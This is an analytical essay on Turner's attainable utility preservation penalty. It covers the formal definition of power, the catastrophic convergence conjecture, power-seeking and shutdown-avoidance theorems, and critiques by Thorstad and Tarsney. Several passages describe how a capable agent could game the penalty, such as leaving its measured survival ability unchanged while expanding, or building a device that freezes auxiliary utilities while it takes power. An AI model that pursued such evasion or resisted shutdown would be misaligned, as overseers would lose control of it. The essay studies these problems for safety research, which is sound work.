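Turner calls the attainable utilities of all kinds of goals, taken together, the attainable utility landscape. He introduces it with a settler who is choosing where to live and asks how easy it is to get drinking water, how fertile the soil is, and whether the hills contain anything to trade. Each answer is an attainable utility for a different goal. If the hills are full of ore that the settler's tools can't extract, the ore is no help until later.

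The table below uses invented numbers for an agent that lives in a forest by the sea and has one of four possible goals. Each goal starts with an attainable utility of 50 out of 100, and the entries show how much each event changes it.

| Goal | News from Iniron | Asteroid lands nearby | Sea floods the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce human suffering | −40 | −50 | −10 |
| Collect pebbles | 0 | −50 | +10 |
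| Keep deer | 0 | −50 | −40 |
| Keep fish | 0 | −50 | +40 |
| **Average change** | −10 | −50 | 0 |
| **Average size of change, ignoring direction** | 10 | 50 | 25 |

The news from Iniron affects only one goal, so it has value impact for an agent that wants to reduce suffering. The asteroid leaves the agent unable to achieve anything, whatever its goal. The flood affects all four goals, but in different directions. It drowns the deer's pasture, makes room for fish, washes in some pebbles, and blocks a road aid workers use.

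In Turner's version of the flood, the deer and the fish are the agents. Both want to survive, but the flood affects them differently because their bodies differ. How an event affects an agent depends on the agent's abilities, position and knowledge as well as its goals. It therefore makes sense to read Turner's "agents in general" as agents that differ only in their goals.

He also sets an exercise in which you win the lottery, spend most of the money on a controlling share of a logging company, and see the company fail two months later. Winning makes you better able to achieve almost any goal. Buying the company helps with goals that involve timber, but hurts the many other goals you could have used the cash for. The failure then takes away whatever you could have done with the shares, including selling them to buy something else.

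### Power as an average over goals

The "average change" row in the table is close to Turner's formal notion of power. Informally, power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives people power, and tying someone up takes it away. Turner noted on AXRP that the French word *pouvoir* means both "to be able to" and "power".

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this into mathematics. They start with a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions, which describes how likely each goal is. The average optimal value of a state $s$ is then

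$$V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\big].$$

In words, draw a goal at random, work out how well an agent with that goal could do from $s$, and average over all the goals. This has two defects as a measure of power. It includes the reward for being in $s$ now, which the agent can no longer influence, and it usually grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The final definition subtracts the present reward and rescales the rest:

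$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Big(V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) - \bar{R}(s)\Big),$$

where $\bar{R}(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$, averaged over the same goals.

In one of Turner's toy examples, an agent can start by taking some candy or waiting. If it waits, it can then choose between a chocolate bar and hugging a friend. Candy, chocolate and hug are all final states, so the agent stays in whichever it picks. Suppose each state gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

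An agent that has taken the candy will receive the candy reward at every later step. The discounted total of these rewards is $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}R(\text{candy})$, and the factor at the front of the definition of power cancels the fraction. This leaves $R(\text{candy})$, which is $1/2$ on average. An agent that has waited can still pick the better of two rewards, and the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is $2/3$ on average. So waiting leaves the agent with more power than taking the candy does. An agent that could choose directly among all three would have a power of $3/4$, and with $n$ final options, its power would be $n/(n+1)$.

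Power also depends on how much the agent cares about the future. At the start of this game, power is close to $2/3$ for a very impatient agent, which considers only whether candy or waiting gives more reward at the next step. It is close to $3/4$ for a very patient agent, which cares mostly about where it ends up.

An event with a large objective impact will normally change an agent's power, since it changes many attainable utilities in the same direction. But the average doesn't show how the changes are spread across goals. In the table above, the news from Iniron lowers the average by 10. An event that lowered the attainable utility of every goal by 10 points would do the same, but only that event would affect agents in general. The flood leaves the average unchanged, though it makes a large difference to an agent that keeps deer or fish.

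In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that the average size of the changes is always at least as large as the change in the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\big|V^*_R(s) - V^*_R(s')\big| \;\ge\; \big|\,\mathbb{E}_{R}[V^*_R(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{R}[V^*_R(s')]\,\big|.$$

For the flood, the inequality is $25 \ge 0$. The AUP penalty uses absolute values, so with randomly drawn auxiliary goals it estimates the left-hand side, up to a constant factor. It would therefore penalize an agent for causing the flood, whereas a penalty on changes in power alone would not.

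Both kinds of impact are small for ordinary movement. Turner shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move between two states in one step each way, the states' optimal values differ by at most 1 for any goal. An irreversible change can lower optimal value by up to 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

### Why the choice of goals matters

There is no single correct distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the choice can determine whether an event raises or lowers the average. The flood leaves the average unchanged only because the four goals have equal weight. The average falls by 24 if keeping deer has a weight of 70% and the other goals 10% each, and rises by 24 if keeping fish has the 70% instead.

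In the candy game, a distribution that contains only the goal of eating candy gives the candy state a power of 1 and the waiting state a power of 0. Turner and colleagues observe that even a state the agent can never leave, such as being switched off, has the maximum power if the only goal considered is to be there. This result is odd if power is supposed to mean control, but it follows from averaging over a single goal.

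According to Turner, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing the distribution over goals changes a state's power by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of goals. If those probabilities never differ by more than 10 percentage points, the state's power changes by at most 0.1. His extreme case compares a goal that gives 1 point everywhere with a goal that gives 0 points everywhere. Every state has a power of 1 under the first and 0 under the second, though the agent has the same options and no reason to prefer any of them. A state's power therefore means little on its own, and it makes more sense to compare two states under the same distribution.

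Turner and colleagues also compare states without choosing one distribution, using a method they liken to a vote. Suppose a goal gives 1 point for candy and nothing for anything else, and we then move the point to each of the other four states in turn. Candy has more power than waiting when the point is on candy, and waiting has more when the point is on chocolate or on the hug. The two tie when the point is on the start or on waiting itself, so waiting wins by two votes to one.

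Whatever goal one begins with, waiting gives the agent more power under at least as many rearrangements of the goal's rewards as it gives less. This is because whenever candy is worth more than both chocolate and the hug, swapping the rewards for candy and chocolate produces a goal for which waiting gives more power. But this count weights every rearrangement equally, and the paper acknowledges that designers may be more likely to specify some goals than others.

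On AXRP, Turner considered goals that may depend on the whole history of what an agent did and saw. In a world without chance, as many of these goals favour going left as going right, in every situation. So an event can be good or bad for agents in general only if some of the stranger goals are left out or given little weight.

The formal definition also assumes that the agent acts optimally, which can overstate real power. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with two rooms. In the left room, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In the right room, nearly all of an astronomical number of actions lead to one outcome, one action leads to a second, and one leads to a third.

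With random rewards as before and a very patient agent, the left room has a power of $2/3$ and the right room $3/4$. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so for practical purposes the right room has a power of $1/2$. A variant of the measure therefore replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows, and this is closer to how impact feels.

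### Where is the line between the two kinds?

A reader doubted that value impact and objective impact were robustly distinct, since Turner had given no test for telling them apart. The reader asked whether an event has objective impact if it affects half of all agents, or a tenth, or one in ten thousand. Turner replied that any natural event affects either a very low or a very high percentage of agents, so he didn't need to draw an exact line. The exceptions he had in mind were contrived, such as a device that shuts down every agent whose goal, written out in code, starts with a 0.

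We can check this reply with a simple model in which a panel has 1,000 buttons, each leading permanently to a different outcome, and goals assign independent random rewards to the outcomes. Each outcome then has the highest reward under one goal in a thousand. Breaking one button lowers the attainable utility of 0.1% of goals, and breaking all but one lowers it for 99.9%. These cases fit Turner's reply, with the second corresponding to the asteroid. But breaking half the buttons lowers attainable utility for half the goals, and the mathematics allows this case too.

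Whether real events tend towards the extremes is an empirical question, and Turner answers it from intuition without counting cases. Intermediate cases are easy to find. Closing the nearest airport is bad for the many goals that involve travelling far but makes little difference to those that involve staying at home. The video game voucher is useful to quite a lot of people, though more have no use for it.

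The lack of a sharp line between value impact and objective impact is less of a problem for the safety proposal than for the terms themselves. The AUP formula doesn't depend on which kind of impact an event has, and an event that affects half of the auxiliary goals gets an intermediate penalty. The distinction matters more when Turner argues in words about what agents in general will want, as he does in the catastrophic convergence conjecture.

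Even an event with objective impact, like the asteroid, doesn't matter to an agent that considers every outcome equally good. Turner sets this case aside because people aren't like that, and because such an agent would do little, so nobody is likely to build or meet one. He adds that such goals are rare in a technical sense. Turner and colleagues show mathematically that if rewards come from a continuous distribution, the probability that two different courses of action are exactly equal in value is zero.

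The indifferent agent is rare even if we don't assume a continuous distribution. Suppose each outcome is independently worth 0 or 1, with equal probability. With three outcomes, the chance that all have the same value is $2 \times (1/2)^3$, or one in four. With 100 outcomes, it is less than one in $10^{29}$.

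## Why would limiting an agent's own power protect other people?

Turner defines impact on people as a change in what they can achieve, but the penalty he proposes depends on what the AI can achieve. One of his examples suggests a link between the two. Suppose you have built a settlement, and Turner takes it over, fortifies it and hires thugs to keep you out. He now has plenty of options, including leaving and letting you have the land back, though he may not choose to. You have almost none. The same act increased his power and reduced yours. Turner argues that if a capable AI ever ruins things for people, it will most likely do so by taking power that it wants for some other purpose.

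### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

The argument starts from the premise that most agents would prefer a different future to the one that would happen without them, so they have a reason to want control over it. Few possible goals include any concern for other agents. A machine that maximizes paperclips and one that maximizes staples will eventually compete, even if they start on opposite sides of the world and neither is hostile to the other.

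Agents with the same goal can still come into conflict. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020) describes two agents, Ogre and Giant, that are each rewarded for their own power. They compete just as two agents rewarded for drinking coffee would compete for the same pot. Most things Ogre might want to do need resources, which Giant will guard to protect its own power. Ogre therefore gains power by overthrowing Giant, since they can't both be in control.

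Turner's conjecture generalizes this: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." He counts a reward function as aligned if every policy that is best for a sufficiently far-sighted agent does what people want, and unaligned otherwise. A catastrophe for someone is an event that destroys their ability to get what they want. It need not be the worst possible outcome, since, as the commenter Andrew Jacob Sauer pointed out, an asteroid strike would at least end torture. Sauer also thought that a benevolent AI ruling the world would count as a catastrophe, because people would have lost control. Turner disagreed, since a powerful agent that helps you get what you want hasn't destroyed your ability to get it.

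Turner derives the conjecture from two claims. One is that as long as people keep control over the future, their long-term attainable utility stays reasonably high. He thinks people's *ability* to get what they value is robust. Given time, energy and resources, they can recover from most setbacks, and something bad in one place doesn't stop them from making things better in another. Human values themselves are much easier to get wrong. A mind that shared all of them except the dislike of repetition might replay a single experience for ever. Martín Soto, another commenter, was less sure about Turner's claim. He thought people regret events like the Holocaust so deeply that enough past suffering might outweigh almost any good they could add later. If he is right, an AI could do lasting harm incidentally and still leave people in control.

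The other claim is that an AI realistically has a reason to take control from people only if doing so gives it more power to pursue its own goal. "Realistically" excludes "evil" goals, which value harm to people for its own sake. The best policy for such a goal is catastrophic, but not because of an incentive to seek power.

Turner also limits the conjecture to agents that act in the real world, or in another complex world that they share with others. This excludes, for example, a perfect player of noughts and crosses, which doesn't take over the world. Some unaligned goals are harmless, such as one that only inaction satisfies, though a commenter noted that installing this goal in an asteroid defence system at the wrong moment could be disastrous. An AI that mismanages an electricity grid might set off a nuclear war without wanting power. Turner accepts that such accidents can happen, and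 claims only that they are not usually the reason a catastrophic policy is best for the agent. He also considers only a single capable AI, not the case where many organizations deploy similar ones.

### From the conjecture to a penalty

If catastrophes come from seeking power, an agent with no incentive to seek power should not cause them. A reader objected that "if A, then B" doesn't imply "if not A, then not B". Turner replied that he meant something stronger: for goals that aren't evil, if the best policy is catastrophic, it is catastrophic because it seeks power. It follows that if the best policy for such a goal doesn't seek power, it isn't catastrophic.

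In a comment on TurnTrout's post, Joe Collman accepted this reading but pointed out that the official wording doesn't express it. He compared the wording to the sentence "people teleported to the moon tend to die because of lack of oxygen". That sentence is true, but people on the moon wouldn't necessarily survive if they had oxygen. Collman worried that readers would accept the weak version of the conjecture and then draw conclusions that need the strong one.

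Knowing why agents cause catastrophes now doesn't tell us what they would do if they were penalized for seeking power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 out of 1,000 unaligned goals have catastrophic best policies, and that 855 of these (95%) are catastrophic because the agent seeks power. If removing the incentive to seek power makes all 855 agents harmless, 45 catastrophes remain. But if a third of the 855 then find another harmful way to do well at their task, 330 remain.

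Turner's next step is to imagine an agent that receives

$$\text{reward for the task} - \lambda \times \text{change in the agent's power},$$

where "power" has its everyday meaning and not the formal one, an average of attainable utility over many goals. He stresses that this conceptual penalty is an idea, distinct from any formula he had published. In effect, designers tell the agent to make paperclips, or paint the car pink, but not to gain power.

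A paperclip maker under this penalty should not build lots of factories or copy itself, since either would leave it able to do far more than before. It shouldn't do nothing either, because then it earns no reward. Turner expects it to make narrow improvements to the efficiency of its production process. Any precise version of the penalty has to specify whether a better process also counts as a gain in power.

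Charlie Steiner, another commenter, asked about an agent that pursues its goal while avoiding objective catastrophes, which ruin the prospects of agents in general. Such an agent would still have a reason to dethrone humans, which is about the worst thing it could do to people without ruining everyone else. Turner answered that he didn't intend an agent to optimize for "not an objective catastrophe". His penalty applies to the agent's own power, so it would penalize the agent for dethroning humans even if every other creature benefited.

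### What the agent no longer needs to know

The conceptual penalty is attractive mainly because it requires little information. The rule "Don't gain power" doesn't mention anyone's goals, so the designers don't need a model of human values. They also don't have to choose a correct description of the outside world, because the agent tracks its own abilities rather than vases or atoms.

In the comments, Steven Byrnes asked whether the agent would then have to find the concept of attainable utility in its model of the world, and whether that was any easier. Turner replied that in reinforcement learning, attainable utility is calculated from reward, which the framework treats as basic. Byrnes pointed out that people have a built-in reward system involving dopamine, yet need a lot of education to understand it. They more or less agreed once Turner explained that he only meant that nobody has to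 locate a human in the agent's model. This removes a real difficulty, but the agent must still be able to judge its own power.

The penalty also lets the agent ignore physical effects that don't change what it can do nearby, such as the rearrangement of unreachable stars. What counts as nearby depends on how easy it is to reach in practice, so someone who lives next to an airport is near many distant places. Turner also imagines an agent in a maze where going north somehow causes a tornado and going south causes a volcanic eruption. To measure impact as physical change, we would have to decide which effects the agent is responsible for. The conceptual penalty doesn't require that decision, because the agent considers only its own power.

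However, the penalty offers little protection against the tornado. Shah, who called this his favourite part of the sequence, accepted this limitation. He thought safety work should mainly aim to stop AI systems from causing catastrophes "intentionally", without trying to guarantee that they never make mistakes.

Turner compares earlier impact measures to tripwires. Their designers hope that an agent can't do great harm without triggering one, but the agent still has strong reason to look for a way around them. An agent with no incentive to gain power should have no reason to do so. Turner therefore considered impact measurement conceptually solved, though he admitted that he hadn't fully worked out how to turn the concept into a working system.

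### The cost to well-meaning agents

The penalty restricts good agents as much as bad ones. Turner gives the example of an agent asked to make the future stable and good on its own. It would have to stop anyone else from creating a dangerous superintelligence. That takes a great deal of power, so the penalty would probably rule the plan out. He concludes that it makes little sense to speak of a low-impact "singleton", a single agent in charge of the world.

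Keeping an AI's power low may be enough if it is the only capable one, but the conjecture leaves out the case where a careless competitor builds another without a penalty. The restrained AI then can't do much to protect anyone.

Turner still expects such agents to do useful work. The task reward carries some information about what people want even when it is partly wrong, so an agent rewarded for making paperclips will prefer plans that make some paperclips. Because the agent hasn't gained power over people, they can also switch it off if they dislike what it starts to do, which gives it a reason to keep their approval.

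A reader worried that an agent trying to preserve everyone's abilities might discover a cure for cancer and keep it secret, since telling people would change what they can do. Turner replied that by "preserving" he meant having no incentive to take power away from people, and not preventing them from benefiting. The conceptual penalty applies to announcing the cure only if the announcement also changes the agent's own power, which might well happen if grateful people give the agent money or influence.

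### Shah's four steps

The conceptual penalty assumes that a limit on one agent protects another. In an exchange with Turner, prompted by a point of Krakovna's, Shah wrote out the reasoning to show where it has a gap:

1. Impact on any agent is a change in that agent's attainable utility.
2. So, to prevent catastrophe by limiting impact, we need to penalize the AI for changing a *human's* attainable utility.
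3. The AI's goal differs from the human's. Otherwise there would be no problem to solve.
4. We need to keep the human able to pursue the human's goal, but the proposal restrains the AI's pursuit of *its* goal. Why should the one lead to the other?

The best answer Shah could think of was also that the AI's power might be an underlying factor linking the two. As long as that power is low, everyone else can pursue their goals about as well as if the AI weren't there, which he took to be roughly what the conjecture amounts to. So if restraining the AI's pursuit of its own goal also keeps its power low, people stay safe.

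This answer assumes that keeping an agent's power low protects other people, and that penalizing the agent's ability to achieve its own goal $R$ keeps its power low. Shah more or less accepted the first premise. When Turner asked which version of the proposal he was criticizing, Shah said that simply keeping the AI's power low would probably work. But he doubted that a formula penalizing the agent's ability to achieve $R$ could do this, unless the penalty were so strong that the agent did nothing, since power covers a wide range of goals and $R$ is only one of them.

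Even the premise Shah accepts needs some care, because it is about an agent that has little power, and the penalty applies to changes in power. The two match only if the agent starts out weak. Turner thought that an agent that already has a lot of power and hasn't yet ruined anything is not much of a threat, since the harm comes when power changes hands. That seems to underestimate the threat from an agent that acquired its abilities during training, before any penalty applied, and hasn't had an occasion to use them.

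### How common is power-seeking?

The conjecture would matter less if few agents had a reason to seek power. Turner and colleagues address this with a series of theorems comparing two actions that lead to separate sets of options. If the first action's set contains a relabelled copy of the second's, then for any reward function, the first action is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of that function as the second.

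Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a small example from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
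| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Staying alive is best in four of the six cases, because an agent can do more things alive than dead. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to being switched off, which models often represent as a single state the agent can never leave. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid this state under most rearrangements of its rewards.

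An optimal agent sometimes passes up power, so the result isn't true by definition. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one road gives the agent more power than the other (3/4 against 2/3, with random rewards) but is the best choice for only a third of goals. For the other goals, that road is a detour.

These theorems assume a finite world that the agent can observe completely, and an agent that acts perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli drop the last assumption. They call a decision-maker retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting at which it chooses death can be matched with $n$ others at which it chooses survival, with no overlap, then it chooses survival at no fewer than $n$ times as many settings as death. For example, a device with a dial from 1 to 6 that chooses death only at 1 chooses survival at the other five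 settings, even though it isn't maximizing anything. A device that always chooses death isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because a useful general system is one that people can direct towards many tasks.

They warn that the word "goal" can mislead, because training on a reward function changes a network's behaviour but doesn't ensure that the finished system pursues that reward in new situations. Turner has since called it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, though his own conjecture does so. On AXRP, he said that the theorems had made him doubt whether maximizing an objective is the right frame for building a safe agent.

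Even in their strongest form, the theorems support only half of Turner's argument, by suggesting that agents with many different goals would seek power. The penalty relies on the other half, that agents which *don't* seek power won't cause catastrophes, and counting the goals that favour power can't establish that.

### Thorstad's critique

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems don't establish much danger either. Even if power is useful for most goals, most agents may not pursue it, and those that do may not go so far that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Arguments for catastrophe only work if agents have almost no such scruples. He adds that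 a tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why a dangerous AI is hard to stop, but not why an AI would be dangerous in the first place.

Thorstad also turns the counting argument against itself by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If they do, designers have an easy fix for power-seeking agents. It seems more likely that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to what agents will do. This is awkward for Turner, who wanted to avoid depending on how one describes the world, because counting options requires someone to decide which differences between states matter.

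Thorstad's most damaging objection is to the step from "most rearrangements" to "likely". He imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. These values can be assigned to the four actions in 24 ways, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. It doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, because his upbringing didn't assign values at random, and neither does the training of an AI. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, but add that it may be hard to find a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

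Much therefore depends on how reliably training produces the intended values. Thorstad is fairly optimistic. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim is to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model knows what people would object to, but weaker evidence about how a system would act when it has real power and something to gain. Thorstad had already separated moral understanding from moral motivation in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and argued that people who expect catastrophe must show that the motivation will be missing.

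Thorstad disputes the claim that many agents would seize control. If he is right, the penalty is less necessary but no less safe. Turner proposes it as a precaution in case designers get the objective wrong, and a precaution can be worth having even if such mistakes are fairly rare.

### Tarsney's partial defence

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is true in the idea that power is useful for most goals. His agents move through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, without collecting rewards along the way, and maximize expected utility. He counts one position as giving more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, and at least one more.

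Tarsney then considers an agent about whose goals we know almost nothing. He assumes that any outcome is as likely as any other to have a given value for the agent, that no pattern of values is impossible, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He proves that such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful of two positions. If the position extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

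But many pairs of positions can't be ranked. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out a single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

| Agent | Rule one out | Raise one |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every outcome except one | 1 | 11/12 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/9 | 1/4 |

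An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome. We can't tell which position a random agent would choose unless we know which kind is more common. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power avoids this problem.

The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every maximizer would want it, unless the agent already expects to do very well or would lose a lot by trying. So the argument that agents seek power by default is strongest for a single AI that could plausibly take over, which is the case Turner had in mind. The argument may be of little use for predicting behavior in a world of many agents, where even the strongest can't realistically dominate and trying to gain power is seriously risky.

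Thorstad's 2026 paper doesn't discuss this argument, but his point about the old lady also applies to it, because Tarsney's agents get their values from a process that favours no outcome over any other. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will get their values this way. He also allows that agents could be averse to seeking power as such. Turner's penalty is in effect an attempt to build in that aversion.

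### When does one agent's power cost another?

Nothing so far shows that an agent must take power from others to gain it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power disempowers other agents.

An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which Thorstad examined in his 2024 paper, deals with resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, and an AI can move resources between them. Suppose that the AI's actions in the humans' region can change the value it gets there by at most 5 units. If it can gain more than 5 units elsewhere by taking that region's resources, leaving the region alone is never its best plan. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and compares the AI's indifference to his own towards the coffee beans he grinds every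 morning. He points out that designers could give the humans' region a large weight, and the AI would then bring resources in. That reply works if the designers can set the weight correctly, but if the AI's goal is unaligned, they have failed to do so.

Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, has argued that even an agent that likes to keep its options open might not want to disempower people, because it would then have fewer agents to interact with. Also, one agent's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. He expects power to become at least partly competitive once agents want different things and won't give way.

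The premise that Shah accepted doesn't require the total amount of power to be fixed. Whether or not it is, an agent with little power can't take control from people, though it may still do harm that needs no lasting gain in power, as with an escaped virus. Where power isn't scarce, the penalty discourages useful work. A cleaning robot that learns to open doors can do more without reducing what its owner can do, but the penalty still applies.

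## Why penalize gains in ability on the primary goal alone?

To turn the conceptual penalty into a formula, designers have to choose a measurable proxy for power. AUP uses auxiliary goals. In 2020, near the end of *Reframing Impact*, Turner asked what would happen if an extremely capable agent had only one auxiliary goal, survival, which gives 1 point for each time step the agent is switched on and 0 otherwise.

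Survival is a fairly good proxy for power. An agent that gathers resources, keeps people away from its off switch or takes over the planet improves its chances of staying switched on, so AUP penalizes it. A weakness is that AUP compares acting with a single step of inaction, and an agent that does nothing for one step can often still protect itself at the next. Turner expected that comparing acting and then waiting a week with just waiting a week would fix this, and that the agent would then be penalized in all the classic stories of an AI catastrophe.

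He still thought a very capable agent could find exceptions. Agents mostly gain power to do better at their own task, and survival is only a means to that. Under this penalty, the ideal plan makes the agent much better at the task but leaves its measured ability to survive unchanged. Such plans may be rare, but a superintelligent agent has a huge number of plans to choose from and a strong reason to look for the rare ones. For instance, it might arrange for something to hold it back only when it tries to improve its chances of survival. It could then gain as much power as it liked without affecting the penalty.

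The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how the two abilities can come apart. An agent runs a paperclip workshop and gets 1 point per clip. Each day it can idle, make 10 clips, or spend the whole day expanding the workshop into a factory that can make 100 clips a day from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted totals are:

- from the factory: $100/(1-0.9) = 1{,}000$
- from the workshop, making 10 clips every day: $10/(1-0.9) = 100$
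- from the workshop, expanding today: $0 + 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 900$

Optimal value assumes the best plan, so the workshop's optimal value is 900 even though it now makes only 10 clips a day.

Suppose the size of the plant doesn't affect whether people leave the agent switched on. The attainable utility for survival is then $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ whatever the agent does today. All three actions have a survival penalty of zero, so the agent expands no matter how large $\lambda$ is.

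More auxiliary goals would make such a gap harder to find. In the 2018 post that introduced AUP, Turner used every computable goal as an auxiliary goal. He argued that if an action changes an agent's ability to achieve its own goal, it must also change its ability to achieve at least one other goal. But this doesn't show how large the other change is, and it doesn't help if the designers use a short list that omits that goal. One reader imagined a list that, apart from the agent's own goal, contained only goals about human behaviour. An agent could then kill everyone and replace them with robots that behaved just as they would have. Turner later accepted that even randomly chosen auxiliary goals have this weakness, since a strong enough agent could build a device that holds its attainable utility for all of them constant while the agent takes power.

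The problem depends on how capable the agent is. Rohin Shah liked the auxiliary goals because he thought they measured power well and would fail only in very strange circumstances, or when something tries hard to make them fail. A superintelligent agent under a penalty would try hard to do that, so Turner looked for a different measure for that case. He didn't recommend the new measure for ordinary side effects like broken vases.

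### Using the task as its own gauge

Turner's change is to drop the auxiliary goals and measure the agent's ability on the primary goal $R$ itself:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\big|\,Q^*_R(s,a) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)\,\big|}{Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

Given the catastrophic convergence conjecture, the penalty should remove the agent's reason to seek power. An agent pursuing $R$ seeks power because power makes it more able to achieve $R$, so the penalty should apply to gains in that ability. If the penalty applied to gains in a different ability, such as survival, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips could become better at making them without being penalized.

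The change also saves designers from having to choose a set of auxiliary goals. The agent only needs to predict how well it could do at its main task, which it has to estimate anyway. $R$ may still be the wrong goal, but that matters less than it might seem, because the penalty uses $R$ to describe what this agent would seek power to achieve, rather than what people want.

In the workshop, the quantities in the formula are:

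| Action today | Reward today | Optimal value of tomorrow's state | Action value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 900 | $0 + 0.9 \times 900 = 810$ |
| Make 10 clips | 10 | 900 | $10 + 0.9 \times 900 = 820$ |
| Expand | 0 | 1,000 | $0 + 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 900$ |

Working has a penalty of $10/810$, or about $0.012\lambda$. Expanding, which the survival penalty did not register, now has a penalty of $90/810$, or about $0.11\lambda$, nine times the penalty for a day's work.

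### A ceiling on what the agent can gain

Turner considered an obvious objection. The agent maximizes the penalized reward $R_{\text{AUP}}$ and not $R$, so perhaps it could become far better at earning penalized reward while its measured ability on $R$ stayed flat. That would be the survival loophole over again. He replied that this is impossible because, in every state,

$$V^*_R(s) \ge V^*_{R_{\text{AUP}}}(s).$$

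To prove it, take any policy $\pi$ and write $p_t$ for the penalty it incurs at step $t$, with $\lambda$ included. The total penalized reward that the agent can expect from this policy is

$$V^{\pi}_{R_{\text{AUP}}}(s) = V^{\pi}_R(s) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t p_t\Big].$$

The penalty is never negative, so the right-hand side is at most $V^{\pi}_R(s)$. No policy earns more $R$ than the best policy for $R$, so $V^{\pi}_R(s)$ is at most $V^*_R(s)$. This holds for every policy, including the one that earns the most penalized reward, so the bound follows.

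The proof works for any penalty that is never negative, including the survival penalty. Unlike the survival penalty, though, the primary-goal penalty measures the ceiling $V^*_R$. Turner concludes that to stop the agent from becoming much better at its real, penalized objective, designers only have to stop it from becoming much better at $R$, which they know because they wrote it.

The bound is too weak to establish that conclusion. The agent's ability on $R$ caps its attainable penalized reward, but that reward can still grow until it reaches the cap. If the agent could already earn 900 under $R$ but only 100 after penalties, its attainable penalized reward could rise ninefold with no change in its ability on $R$. Turner noted in a footnote that this growth is possible. He didn't think it was a big deal, but he flagged it as an assumption. The bound also concerns only the agent's own prospects,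 so any conclusion about other people's safety still depends on the conjecture.

### Leaving out immediate reward

An action value includes today's reward, so the formula penalizes the agent for earning reward as well as for becoming more able to earn it. In the workshop, the formula penalizes the agent for making 10 clips, even though this leaves it exactly as able to earn reward later as idling would.

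Even the small penalty on work means that no value of $\lambda$ makes the agent settle for 10 clips a day. An agent that makes 10 clips every day earns $100 - 0.123\lambda$ in total. An agent that expands is penalized $0.11\lambda$ on the first day and another $0.11\lambda$ for each day of work in the factory, and earns $900 - 1.11\lambda$ in total. Both totals reach zero at $\lambda = 810$, and expanding earns more at every lower value, so the agent expands if $\lambda$ is below 810 and idles if it is above.

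Turner therefore removed the immediate reward and compared only the states that follow. Write $s'_a$ for the next state if the agent takes action $a$, and $s'_\varnothing$ for the next state if it does nothing. The penalty becomes

$$\lambda\,\frac{\big|\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'_\varnothing)]\,\big|}{Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}.$$

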